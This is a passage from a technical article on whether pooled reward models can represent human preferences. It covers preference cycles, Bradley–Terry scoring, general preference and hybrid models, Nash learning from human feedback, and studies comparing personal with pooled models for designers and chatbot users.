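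Butler and Pogrebna's set with X, Y and Z reaches this maximum. The loop in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81, and the opposite loop has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81. The total is 8/27, or about 30 percent, so random sampling can't explain why about 60 percent of the students gave circular answers.

Loops are less common with most gambles. Suppose A pays $6 with a chance of 80 percent and $1 otherwise, B always pays $4, and C pays $5 with a chance of 20 percent and nothing otherwise. A person who chooses by random sampling picks A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent and A over C 96 percent. The three answers form a loop only 6.4 percent of the time, although the person has no ranking in mind.

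Memory reduces the rate of loops further. Rubinstein and Segal consider a person who compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and remembers the imagined outcome only from the previous comparison. The maximum rate for this person is 1/4. If the three gambles are identical and have a continuous range of outcomes, the rate is only 1/12, compared with 1/4 for someone who remembers nothing. If someone else chooses the order of the comparisons to avoid loops, the maximum falls to 1/16 for gambles with two outcomes each.

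Someone who imagines one outcome for each gamble and remembers them all will never produce a preference cycle, however arbitrary those outcomes are. So even if a designer's answers contain no cycles, the designer might have ranked the gambles differently on another day.

For these reasons, Rubinstein and Segal argue that a small number of cycles doesn't prove that people have transitive preferences and occasionally make mistakes. But if a person applies random sampling to identical gambles, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of gambles grows. A low cycle rate is therefore stronger evidence of stable preferences when there are many closely matched options than when there are only three or four.

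The same argument applies to panels. If five people independently choose between the gambles A, B and C above by random sampling, their majorities form a loop only 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent if each person had a random ranking. The majorities usually follow an order because A usually pays more than B and B usually pays more than C. A loop rate below that of random rankings therefore doesn't require any of the raters to have a ranking, let alone the same one.

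An aggregate model would still work well for this panel. Bradley–Terry scores that give 80 percent for A against B and for B against C imply 94 percent for A against C, close to the true 96 percent. A personal model could do no better than the true percentages, because these people do not differ in any lasting way. But five people with stable but different tastes can also produce few cycles, and a personal model could be much more accurate for them. Repeating the questions, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, would distinguish the two panels.

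## Rated answers from language models

Chatbot developers train a kind of preference model called a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Each record contains a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, if the chosen answer scores 0.5 and the rejected one 1.0, the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 38 percent, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's.

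Because a reward model takes the text of the prompt and the answer as input, it can score answers that nobody has compared. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Votes on a prompt with only two answers cannot form a cycle. Circular preferences could still affect training indirectly. People might tend to prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to cautious ones, and cautious answers to brief ones, and no set of scores could reflect all three tendencies.

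### When scores can match the majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the Annals of Statistics, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) examine when scores can represent pooled preferences. They require only that if more than half of people prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. The size of the difference doesn't have to match the size of the majority. They prove that, if no pair of answers is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

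Preferences based on a single score per answer cannot form a cycle. Conversely, if majority preferences have no ties or cycles, they rank all the answers in one order, so the lowest-ranked answer can score 1, the next 2, and so on.

Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely a cycle is, under these assumptions:

- At least three raters each have a complete, consistent ranking of all *n* answers to a prompt.
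- The raters draw their rankings independently from a Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight, and a rater fills first place by picking an answer with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on.
- The weights stay between two fixed limits, however many answers there are.

With equal weights, this is the random-ordering null. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*) for positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, so it approaches 1 as the number of answers, *n*, grows. A bound of the same form holds for unequal weights, but the constants depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights.

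Dividing the answers into separate groups of three shows why. In a Luce model, a rater's ordering of one group is independent of their ordering of another, so each group has a separate chance of producing a cycle. With five raters and equal weights, that chance is 5/72. A hundred answers contain 33 such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle among them is about 91 percent. The true figure for all the answers is higher, because these groups are only 33 of the 161,700 possible triples.

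### One cycle among many triples

Cycles can be rare among the answers even when there is a high chance of at least one. With five raters and random rankings, the expected share of cyclic triples is 5/72, or 6.9 percent, whether there are three answers or a hundred. Adding answers makes at least one cycle almost certain, but it does not make any particular triple more likely to be cyclic.

A measure based on the number of cyclic triples avoids this problem. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) discusses the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith proposed in 1940. This coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. For example, 21 chatbots form 1,330 triples, of which at most 385 can be cyclic. If exactly one is cyclic, the coefficient is 0.997, even though no set of scores can match every majority.

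A reward model can perfectly represent the population described by Liu and colleagues' Luce model, although they conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences and that developers should model pairwise preferences directly. In the Luce model, the chance that a rater puts A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the score, so a reward model with these scores predicts every win rate in the population exactly.

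The cycles come from asking only a few people. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. Three raters produce a cycle 2.5 percent of the time, less than half the null rate of 5.6 percent. With 101 raters, cycles practically disappear, as they do in large electorates. The constants for unequal weights therefore have to depend on the number of raters.

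The limits on the weights also affect how to interpret the result. If the highest weight is ten times the lowest and 100 answers are evenly spaced between them on a logarithmic scale, the population splits about 50.6 to 49.4 between neighbouring answers. A small panel will often prefer the less popular one. But a reward model that puts two such answers in the wrong order does users very little harm, since nearly half of them prefer that order anyway.

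The theorem about scores and cycles is more useful than the probability result for deciding whether an aggregate model is adequate, because it applies to any population, including one with rotated factions. The probability result does not show that people who rate chatbots are divided into such factions.

### Win rates that break the model without a cycle

Matching the majority is easier than predicting how large each majority is. Around any loop, the differences between Bradley–Terry scores add up to zero, so the odds must satisfy a product rule:

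odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) × odds(C over A) = 1

Every cycle breaks this rule because all three of its odds are above 1, but many sets of win rates without a cycle break it too.

Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time. Each result has odds of 1.5 to 1, so under a Bradley–Terry model the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69 percent. If A beats C only 52 percent of the time, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 48/52, or 2.08, instead of the 1 that the model requires. The majority order is still ABC, with no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit the results exactly. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit predicts 54 percent for A against B and for B against C, and 58 percent for A against C, an error of about six points on every pair.

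Ordinary raters can produce such results. They occur if 52 percent of people hold the ranking ABC, 32 percent CBA, 8 percent BCA and 8 percent CAB. More than half of this population shares one ranking, so there is no cycle, but the large opposing group makes the win rates incompatible with a single set of scores.

A perfect fit doesn't rule out factions either, because equal scores fit the even splits that two equal, opposite camps produce.

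### Testing the product rule

With three answers, researchers can run a simple test by comparing the logarithm of the product, which should be zero, with its standard error. They would need about 180 votes on each pair to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the departure in the example above at the usual 5 percent significance level, so five raters are far too few.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, describe a more general test. They fit a score for each item, add up the squared differences between the observed and predicted results, and compare the total with what chance would produce if the scores were correct. They develop the method for continuous measurements, such as how much better one item is than another, and outline how to adapt it to votes. The test can cover all the items or just three, but the compared pairs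 must form a loop. If people compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, some set of scores always fits perfectly. The same is true of reward-model data with one pair per prompt, unless the researchers group similar answers together.

Singh and Davidov also show that the fitted scores depend on how often people compare each pair, unless differences in scores fully explain the results. In the example with win rates of 60, 60 and 52 percent, scores fitted without any votes on A against C imply that A beats C 69 percent of the time. If nearly all the votes are on A against C, the figure is 52 percent. A chatbot's position on a leaderboard can therefore depend on which opponents the organisers assign to it.

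Using scores still has a good statistical justification. If every pair has the same number of comparisons and the scores explain the results, the estimated difference between two items has a variance about *K*/2 times smaller than an estimate from that pair alone, where *K* is the number of items. For 20 chatbots, that is a factor of ten. When votes are scarce, an aggregate model with a small systematic error may therefore predict better than a separate estimate for each pair.

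Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, calculate how large a departure from Bradley–Terry must be before a test can reliably detect it. If people compare all pairs of *n* items *k* times each, this threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nk*), so quadrupling the votes on each pair halves it. They also prove that a departure of order 1/√*n*, which is small when there are many items, can be enough to make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking, which orders items by their average win rates.

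*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) reports a test of this kind on human votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where users choose between two chatbots' answers to a prompt. The researchers took groups of 5 to 21 chatbots and tested the Bradley–Terry model and the similar Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve to convert score differences into probabilities. The share of samples that exceeded the threshold for a poor fit rose from about 10 percent with few chatbots to about 60 percent with 21.

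This is evidence that a model with one score per chatbot doesn't fully explain the votes, but it doesn't measure how often cycles occur. Larger groups contain more pairs, so the test can detect smaller departures from that model, including many that don't change the majority order. The analysis also kept the direction of each comparison, so a tendency to favour whichever answer appears first could cause a misfit by itself, as home advantage does in sport.

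### Models that can represent cycles

A preference model can represent a cycle if it reads both answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. This takes more computation, because ranking eight answers requires 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. The prediction may also depend on which answer comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) with a general preference model. The model gives each answer a list of numbers, and a fixed formula combines two answers' lists into the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log-odds. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formula is a modern version of a method for extending utility theory to circular preferences.

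In the simplest version, two numbers place each answer on a circle. The log-odds that A beats B equal the sine of the angle from A to B times a scale that depends on the prompt. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart and the scale is 0.8, each beats the next in about two out of three comparisons, as on Condorcet's panel. If all the answers lie within less than half the circle, they cannot form a cycle. With more numbers per answer, the model can reproduce any pattern of win rates.

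In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a general preference model of a fixed size cannot always represent both a complicated cycle and an answer that beats everything in it. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score difference to the circular part. A high enough score puts the best answer ahead of all the others, while the circular part can represent a loop among those others.

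Zhang and colleagues tested their model on artificial preference cycles, which they built from AI ratings of different qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted all the preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50 and 63 percent right. A Bradley–Terry model could have got at most 67 percent right, because any set of scores gets at least one of the three pairs in a three-way cycle wrong. The cycles were artificial, so the experiment shows what the models can represent but provides no evidence that people have such preferences.

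They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and compared them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a base language model of two billion parameters, the general preference model averaged 82.29 percent and the Bradley–Terry model 74.85 percent. With eight billion parameters, the averages were 91.90 and 90.56 percent.

Huang and colleagues found smaller differences on RewardBench 2, a harder test. The table gives their average scores, in percent, for the two sizes of base model.

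| Preference model | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference, two numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General preference, four numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, score plus two numbers | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, score plus four numbers | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The hybrid's best results are 1.70 and 0.85 points above Bradley–Terry. The general preference model beats Bradley–Terry in only one of four comparisons, by half a point.

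### Cycles or added flexibility

These gains don't show that human preferences are circular. Most RewardBench items require picking the better of two answers, and most RewardBench 2 items require picking the best of four. A model that gives each answer a single score could get all of these items right, so the more flexible models must be better at learning which answers are good, rather than at representing cycles in the test. Circular patterns in the training data might still explain part of the difference, if fitting scores to them distorts what a Bradley–Terry model learns about other answers.

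A more flexible model can also help when there are no cycles. If A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and A beats C 52 percent of the time, a general preference model with two numbers per answer can reproduce all three rates exactly. It places B about 84 degrees from A on a circle, and C another 84 degrees further on, with a scale of 0.41. There is no cycle because all three answers are within half the circle. Bradley–Terry scores would get the size of at least one of these majorities wrong.

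On RewardBench, the general preference model made about 30 percent fewer errors than Bradley–Terry with the smaller base model but only 14 percent fewer with the larger one. If cycles were the main obstacle, we would expect the advantage to persist, because a larger model that produces one score still can't represent a cycle. This comparison is only suggestive, since the larger model may have had fewer difficult items left to correct.

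For the circular part of the hybrid to represent only cycles, the answers' positions must in theory average out to the centre of the circle. When the average is off-centre, part of the circular term is another score difference. Huang and colleagues found an average position of about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model, more than halfway from the centre to the edge. They acknowledge that the circular part may have learned some information about the overall order.

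Some of the results are also fragile. When Huang and colleagues removed a restriction on the circular part of the larger hybrid with four numbers, the hybrid's average rose from 70.67 to 71.25 percent, above the best result for any complete version. They highlight the hybrid's advantage on items with several equally correct answers, where it scored 74.51 percent against 73.53 for Bradley–Terry with the larger base model. These figures correspond to 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102.

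A better experiment would compare a general preference model with an equally flexible model that cannot produce cycles. Researchers could also count how often the general model predicts a cycle among real answers, then ask people to compare those answers. If people's choices formed the predicted cycles, that would be much stronger evidence for models that allow cycles than a higher average score.

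Improving the training data can matter more than changing the model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models using only the Bradley–Terry objective, on 26 million selected pairs labeled by people and by language models guided by human judgments. Their best model scored highest on all seven benchmarks they used. A model with eight billion parameters scored 78.2 percent on RewardBench 2, and an earlier model of the same size from the same company scored 71.8. This gain of 6.4 points is several times the hybrid's advantage, but better data may not explain all of it because the two models started from different base models.

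*Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that changing the training objective gave no consistent improvement in one series of larger models, although this may not hold for other series. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the newer model correctly predicted 70.6 percent of choices, up from 62.2 percent for the earlier model. The remaining errors could come from noise, cycles, the model's mistakes or differences between people, which personalised reward models address.

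### Choosing answers through a game

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the score with a model of pairwise preferences. Two language models then play a game in which the objective of each is to produce answers that people will prefer to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither model can improve its chances of being preferred by changing how often it gives each answer.

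Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent and C to A 55 percent. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry scores put B first, because it has the highest average win rate. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would always give B, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B. At the equilibrium, a chatbot would instead give A four times in seven, C twice and B once. This mixture wins exactly half the time against any of the three answers.

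Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium uses more than one answer only if no answer beats all the others by majority. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote, so the equilibrium is always to give the fourth. The cycle doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it prevents any set of scores from matching all the majorities.

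They see the mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences. Under the Luce model, the chance that one answer beats all the others approaches zero as the number of answers, *n*, grows, so mixtures become the usual result. With five raters, this chance falls roughly in proportion to *n*^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

But mixing doesn't depend on the size of the minority or the strength of its preferences. If 60 percent of people rank the answers ABC and 40 percent rank them CBA, the equilibrium is to always give A, the minority's least favourite answer. A faction benefits only if its votes help prevent any one answer from beating all the others. These results describe training without a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. In practice, such a penalty can preserve some variety with either method.

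Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each trained chatbots with related games and reported some gains over training with Bradley–Terry scores. Both groups measured these gains with automated judges, so the results don't show whether people preferred the answers.

### Cycles in human votes on chatbots

A limited search found no published cycle rate, with a suitable null for comparison, for human votes on chatbot answers from public arenas or panels. Research on circular preference models mostly cites evidence from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite the Danish poll about possible prime ministers as evidence that real preferences can be circular, and Zhang and colleagues cite Tversky's experiment with gambles. Ma and colleagues developed an equilibrium method for comparing chatbots, but their main experiments use simulated voters and three external judges rather than votes from arena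 users.

Cycles on an arena leaderboard would be easy to count but harder to interpret. Each vote usually concerns a different prompt, and different people judge different pairs, so neither the random-ordering null nor a comparison with the designers' panels would be appropriate. A better null would be the number of cyclic triples in votes simulated from fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with as many votes on each pair as the arena collected.

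Sampling error alone can produce a substantial rate of preference cycles when chatbots are closely matched. Suppose A beats B 51 percent of the time, B beats C 51 percent and A beats C 52 percent, which fits a Bradley–Terry model almost exactly. With 1,000 independent votes on each pair, the observed majorities form a cycle about 12 percent of the time. If the true win rates are 60, 60 and 69 percent, the same number of votes almost never produces a cycle.

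Even a cycle too strong to be sampling error can arise when users agree about every answer. Suppose prompts are split equally among mathematics, programming and writing, and everyone ranks three chatbots ABC on mathematics, BCA on programming and CAB on writing. The pooled votes then form a cycle with majorities of two to one. A single score per chatbot couldn't reproduce this cycle, but an aggregate reward model could still predict every choice, because it scores each answer based on the prompt.

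To learn whether the raters themselves produce cycles, researchers would need several people to rank the same answers to the same prompts. The researchers could then compare the results with those expected from random orderings for the same number of answers and raters, as in the study of the designers. They should also report the share of cyclic triples and keep each person's rankings.

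## Pooled models tested against personal models

Cycle counts are only indirect evidence of whether a personal model would predict people's choices better than a pooled one. Several research groups have tested this directly by fitting both kinds of model to data from the same people and comparing their predictions on new choices.

### Personal models for interface designers

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) ran this test on professional designers' judgments of mobile app screens. They had language models write the code for 400 screens, four for each of 100 descriptions. Twenty designers each judged all six pairs of screens for every description, or 600 pairs each, for a total of 12,000 judgments. For each pair, a designer called one screen "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie.

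On average, two designers agreed about the winner 62.4 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects this figure for chance by dividing the observed rate of disagreement by the rate expected if the answers were shuffled at random, then subtracting the result from 1. It is about 0 for random answers and 1 for full agreement. The designers disagreed 37.6 percent of the time, and shuffled answers would disagree about 50 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25.

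Thirteen of the designers also explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in view. They also differed over light and dark themes, decorative images, and how strongly a screen should emphasise its main button. If these are lasting tastes, a personal model should be able to learn them.

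Peng and colleagues started from UIClip, a model that scores a screenshot by how well it matches a text such as "well-designed settings page". They trained a separate copy for each designer on 360 of that designer's judgments, changing only the last layer to keep the model from memorising them. Training pushes the preferred screen's score above the other's by a set margin, which is larger if the designer called the screen much better. For comparison, they trained one copy on all 7,200 training judgments and another on a random 360 of them. The table shows how often each model predicted a designer's answers on 120 other pairs.

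| Model | Correct winner | Exact answer out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, 360 judgments | 60.16% | 34.37% |
| Personal, 360 judgments, strength ignored | 57.24% | 28.89% |
| Pooled, 7,200 judgments | 57.45% | 41.23% |
| Pooled, 360 judgments | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| UIClip without this training | 55.07% | 23.97% |

The personal models used a twentieth as many judgments as the large pooled model and beat it by 2.7 percentage points, or about 65 of the 2,400 test judgments. Peng and colleagues give no margins of error, and the 2,400 results are not independent because all the designers judged the same 120 test pairs.

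The pooled model's larger training set contained 20 opinions on each of the same 360 pairs, but no additional screens. Where the designers split evenly, their opinions cancelled out. The comparison therefore shows that other designers' opinions are a poor substitute for a designer's own, but not how a pooled model would perform with 20 times as many screens.

Part of the personal models' advantage may come from differences in how designers used the scale. One designer chose a "much better" option for 94 percent of pairs, and another for fewer than 1 percent. The pooled model learns from a mixture of these habits, while each personal model learns from one designer's consistent use of the scale. When Peng and colleagues left strength of preference out of the training, the personal models' accuracy fell to 57.24 percent, slightly below the large pooled model's. They do not report a pooled model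 trained the same way, so it is unclear how much of the advantage reflects different tastes in screens.

Pooled models were almost seven percentage points more accurate than personal models at predicting the exact answer. The personal models did worse than always answering "B better than A", the most common choice, which would have been right about 39 percent of the time.

A second experiment used four general-purpose models, including GPT-5. For each test pair, the researchers put eight similar pairs into the prompt as examples, with either the designer's own labels or an average of everyone's. The designer's own labels raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Without any examples, GPT-5 identified 57.70 percent of winners correctly, slightly more than the large pooled version of UIClip.

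None of these models came close to the limit for an aggregate model. In a large population with the designers' level of agreement, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right between 62 and 75 percent of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across pairs. The pooled model had not learned everything that designers share, and the personal models did better because a designer's own judgments were more efficient training data here.

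Peng and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to slides and posters, but they tested it only on mobile screens. Even among these, agreement varied from 72 percent for forms to 54–57 percent for login pages, camera screens and media players, so the value of a personal model may vary too. Every designer judged all six pairs among four screens, so researchers could also use the data to count the cycles for each description and check whether personal models help more where cycles are common.

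### Models trained on the graphic rankings

The designers who ranked graphics for Zhu and colleagues agreed on about 58 percent of pairs, less than the interface designers did, so a personal model would have at least as much disagreement to explain. Zhu and colleagues trained only aggregate models on these rankings. They used an existing model to convert each image and the written brief behind it into lists of numbers, then trained small networks to predict which of two images the designers would prefer.

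Zhu and colleagues' best network that scores each image separately matched the panel's majority on 58.3 percent of pairs. A network that takes both images together reached 61.1 percent. Both figures come from the validation data used to compare versions, so the winning version's figure is probably a little too high. Almost all the improvement came from pairs on which the designers split three to two. On pairs where all five agreed, accuracy fell from 67.7 to 65.3 percent.

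The network got a third of the unanimous pairs wrong. The designers agreed on these pairs, so a personal model would have no disagreement to explain. Much of the network's error must therefore come from failing to recognise qualities that all the designers saw.

Zhu and colleagues compare the 61.1 percent with a ceiling of 74.1 percent, which they describe as the accuracy of a single rater against the majority of the other four. But they calculate it by dividing the winning side's votes by five, so each rater's own vote helps decide the majority that the rater is supposed to predict.

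The difference is largest when the panel splits three to two. The formula counts the three designers in the majority as right, which gives 0.6. If one of them is left out, the other four split two to two, so there is no majority to match. If a designer in the minority is left out, the other four are three to one against that designer. Counting ties as half right, the correct figure is 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.3.

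| Vote on a pair | Share of pairs | Published formula | Rater against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

Excluding ties instead gives about 0.64. Under the published formula, five people flipping coins would have a ceiling of 0.69, even though each would match the majority of the others only half the time.

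The corrected figure isn't an upper limit on the network's accuracy either, because the network predicts the majority of all five designers, and a good model could do that better than any one designer predicts the other four. The 74.1 percent is the largest share of the designers' individual choices that any aggregate model could predict correctly, since such a model can do no better than choose the majority's preference on every pair. A personal model could in principle exceed it.

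Zhu and colleagues report no mixture or personal model, so they did not test their recommendation of an aggregate model. Their data would support a test, because each designer ranked four images for 80 prompts on each criterion. This gives 480 pairs, more than the 360 that Peng and colleagues used for training. One group of designers judged the five criteria that concern aesthetics, and one member of this group was in the pair that agreed least on every one of them. A personal model could help show whether this designer had unusual but predictable tastes or was less consistent.

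### Personal and pooled models for chatbots

The largest comparison with real users favours personal models only slightly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back people who had taken part in PRISM, a study in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of them talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

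- a generic model
- the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a set of numbers for each participant
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants preferred both chatbots trained on PRISM ratings, one pooled and one personal, to the generic chatbot and to the one with a description in its prompt. But the personal chatbot had only "marginal gains" over the pooled one.

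Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can adapt to people indirectly. If people with different tastes also ask different kinds of questions, the model can learn which answers suit each kind of question without knowing who is asking. The participants' tastes may also have changed over the two years, which would put the personal version at a disadvantage.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates the personal part of a reward model from the part shared by all users. An existing reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers. The paper's model then learns a set of weights on these numbers for the whole population, plus a correction for each user. Setting every correction to zero leaves an aggregate model, so the change in accuracy measures what the corrections add.

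Corrections for individual users added almost nothing. One test used 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the corrections changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the variation between runs. The population weights beat the original reward model by 3.0 points, and by almost as much for users whose choices were not used in training. When a new user had made only five comparisons, adding a correction lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

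To check that the method could detect personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with conflicting preferences. Personal models predicted 91 percent of these users' choices correctly, and a single pooled model predicted 52 percent. They also altered the PRISM data to contain two groups with opposite tastes. On that data, personal models reached 88 percent and a pooled model 57 percent. The method can find strong, opposed factions, which the cycle test misses. It could still overlook weaker differences, or tastes that the original reward model's numbers don't capture.

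The amount of data per person also affects the result. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), established methods that supply a user's history to the model clearly beat the pooled Bradley–Terry model on a collection of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, but not on PRISM, which has fewer ratings per person. The paper also introduces a method that trains a model specifically to adapt from a few examples, and this method did beat the pooled model. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports gains for a new personal model over an earlier one.

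In the tests for *P-GenRM*, pooled Bradley–Terry models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters predicted 63.3 and 63.4 percent of choices on PRISM, respectively, so a larger pooled model is not an obvious alternative to personalisation on that dataset. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the larger model predicted 71.1 percent and the smaller one 67.2 percent.

Mistakes in preparing the data can change measured accuracy by much more than these differences. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier personal method, Low-Rank Reward Modeling, stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing the error cut accuracy from about 98 percent to 59 percent, no better than the original reward model.

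Many benchmarks also use artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three benchmarks commonly used to test personal reward models. In two, the users are designed to care about different qualities of an answer, and in the third, they are simulated by combining existing reward models. These users have distinct and stable preferences by design, so a method that succeeds with them can learn personal tastes, but real people's tastes may not be distinct or stable enough to make the method worthwhile.

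*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) presents the opposite case, in which general reward models fall far short on user-specific preferences. Across three broad topics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 66 and 75 percent, and a 20-billion-parameter version scored between 63 and 67 percent. An oracle, used as an upper limit, was almost always right. These results show that general models miss information about what a particular user wants, but not how much of it a developer could learn from the user's past choices.

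These results give developers little reason to expect a large gain from personal reward models for general chatbot use. But they don't show that users share one preference ordering. The pooled models were wrong about a third of the time in the tests on PRISM and Community Alignment.

### Demographic groups and taste groups

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, suggests that age, country and education are poor substitutes for information about a person's taste. Developers who look for factions often start with these traits because surveys record them. In the study, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to pairs of anonymous chatbots. They compared each pair on four qualities, such as task performance and communication style, and chose an overall winner.

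Prolific says that demographics explain about 1 percent of how people judge. One figure it relies on is how much of the variation in the length of people's optional comments can be predicted from their demographic group. Another is an association of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, between demographics and style of judgment, such as whether a person's ratings all favour the same chatbot. The figures behind Prolific's statement do not directly measure which chatbot people prefer.

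People could belong to factions that demographics don't predict. Suppose half the people of every age and country always prefer brief answers and the other half prefer detailed ones. A model given each person's age and country would predict their preference correctly half the time, while a personal model could be right nearly every time.

Prolific also looked for groups in the votes themselves. Its best models predicted the winner about 66 percent of the time. Mixture models with latent groups did no better, and giving a language model a person's earlier reasoning changed accuracy by only about a percentage point. These results favour an aggregate model, but most participants supplied too few votes for a strong test. In the data Prolific analysed for styles of judgment, 9,681 people had made two or more comparisons and 2,386 had made five or more, whereas Peng and colleagues trained each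 personal model on 360 comparisons.

People had lasting habits in how they judged. Someone who had shown a pattern of ratings once was, on average, 2.7 times as likely to show it again as expected by chance. Some of this consistency could reflect how people fill in forms, since a person who always ticks the same chatbot on every quality would produce a stable pattern. The patterns also come from the same ratings as the choice of winner, so they can't be used to predict that choice in advance.

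Small demographic differences, added up over many people, can still reorder chatbots that are almost tied. Some chatbots therefore ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

Prolific recruits human participants and sells access to them, so it would benefit commercially if developers believed they needed to learn more about individual raters. Its mixture models brought no improvement, a result that does not obviously serve that interest. But the conclusion that demographics are nearly useless supports its plans for psychological profiles of participants, an approach it has not yet tested.

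### Different standards behind pooled labels

Labels can conflict because people applied different standards, even if each person's choices are stable. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a label but is missing from the model's input. This can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or whether the rater was thinking about helpfulness or safety.

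They showed that standard training on such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate. Suppose a user asks about a dangerous procedure. Answer A gives full instructions, B explains the procedure with warnings but omits the riskiest details, and C refuses to help. Sixty percent of raters judge by helpfulness and rank the answers A, B, C, while 40 percent judge by safety and rank them B, C, A.

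| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Sixty percent of raters rank A first, so A beats each of the other two answers by majority. But B has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B first. The model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do.

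This example has no cycle, so Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some set of scores matches every majority. Standard training does not find those scores. An aggregate model may therefore not follow the majority even when the cycle rate is zero.

The result also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Adding C, a refusal that nobody ranks first, gives B the highest score.

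B may be the more acceptable choice even though the majority prefers A, because nobody ranks B last, whereas 40 percent of raters rank A last. But a developer who sees only the scores will not know that the two groups disagreed, or that the result depended on including C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may have applied different standards. A more direct remedy is to record the standard with each label. In the example, one model could then predict helpfulness and another safety, and the developer would decide how to combine them. Zhu and colleagues similarly asked designers about nine criteria separately, although designers could still interpret a criterion such as "visual hierarchy" in different ways.

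A personal model helps only if each person tends to apply the same standard across questions. If everyone switches between helpfulness and safety from one question to the next, knowing who gave a label does little to help predict which standard it reflects.

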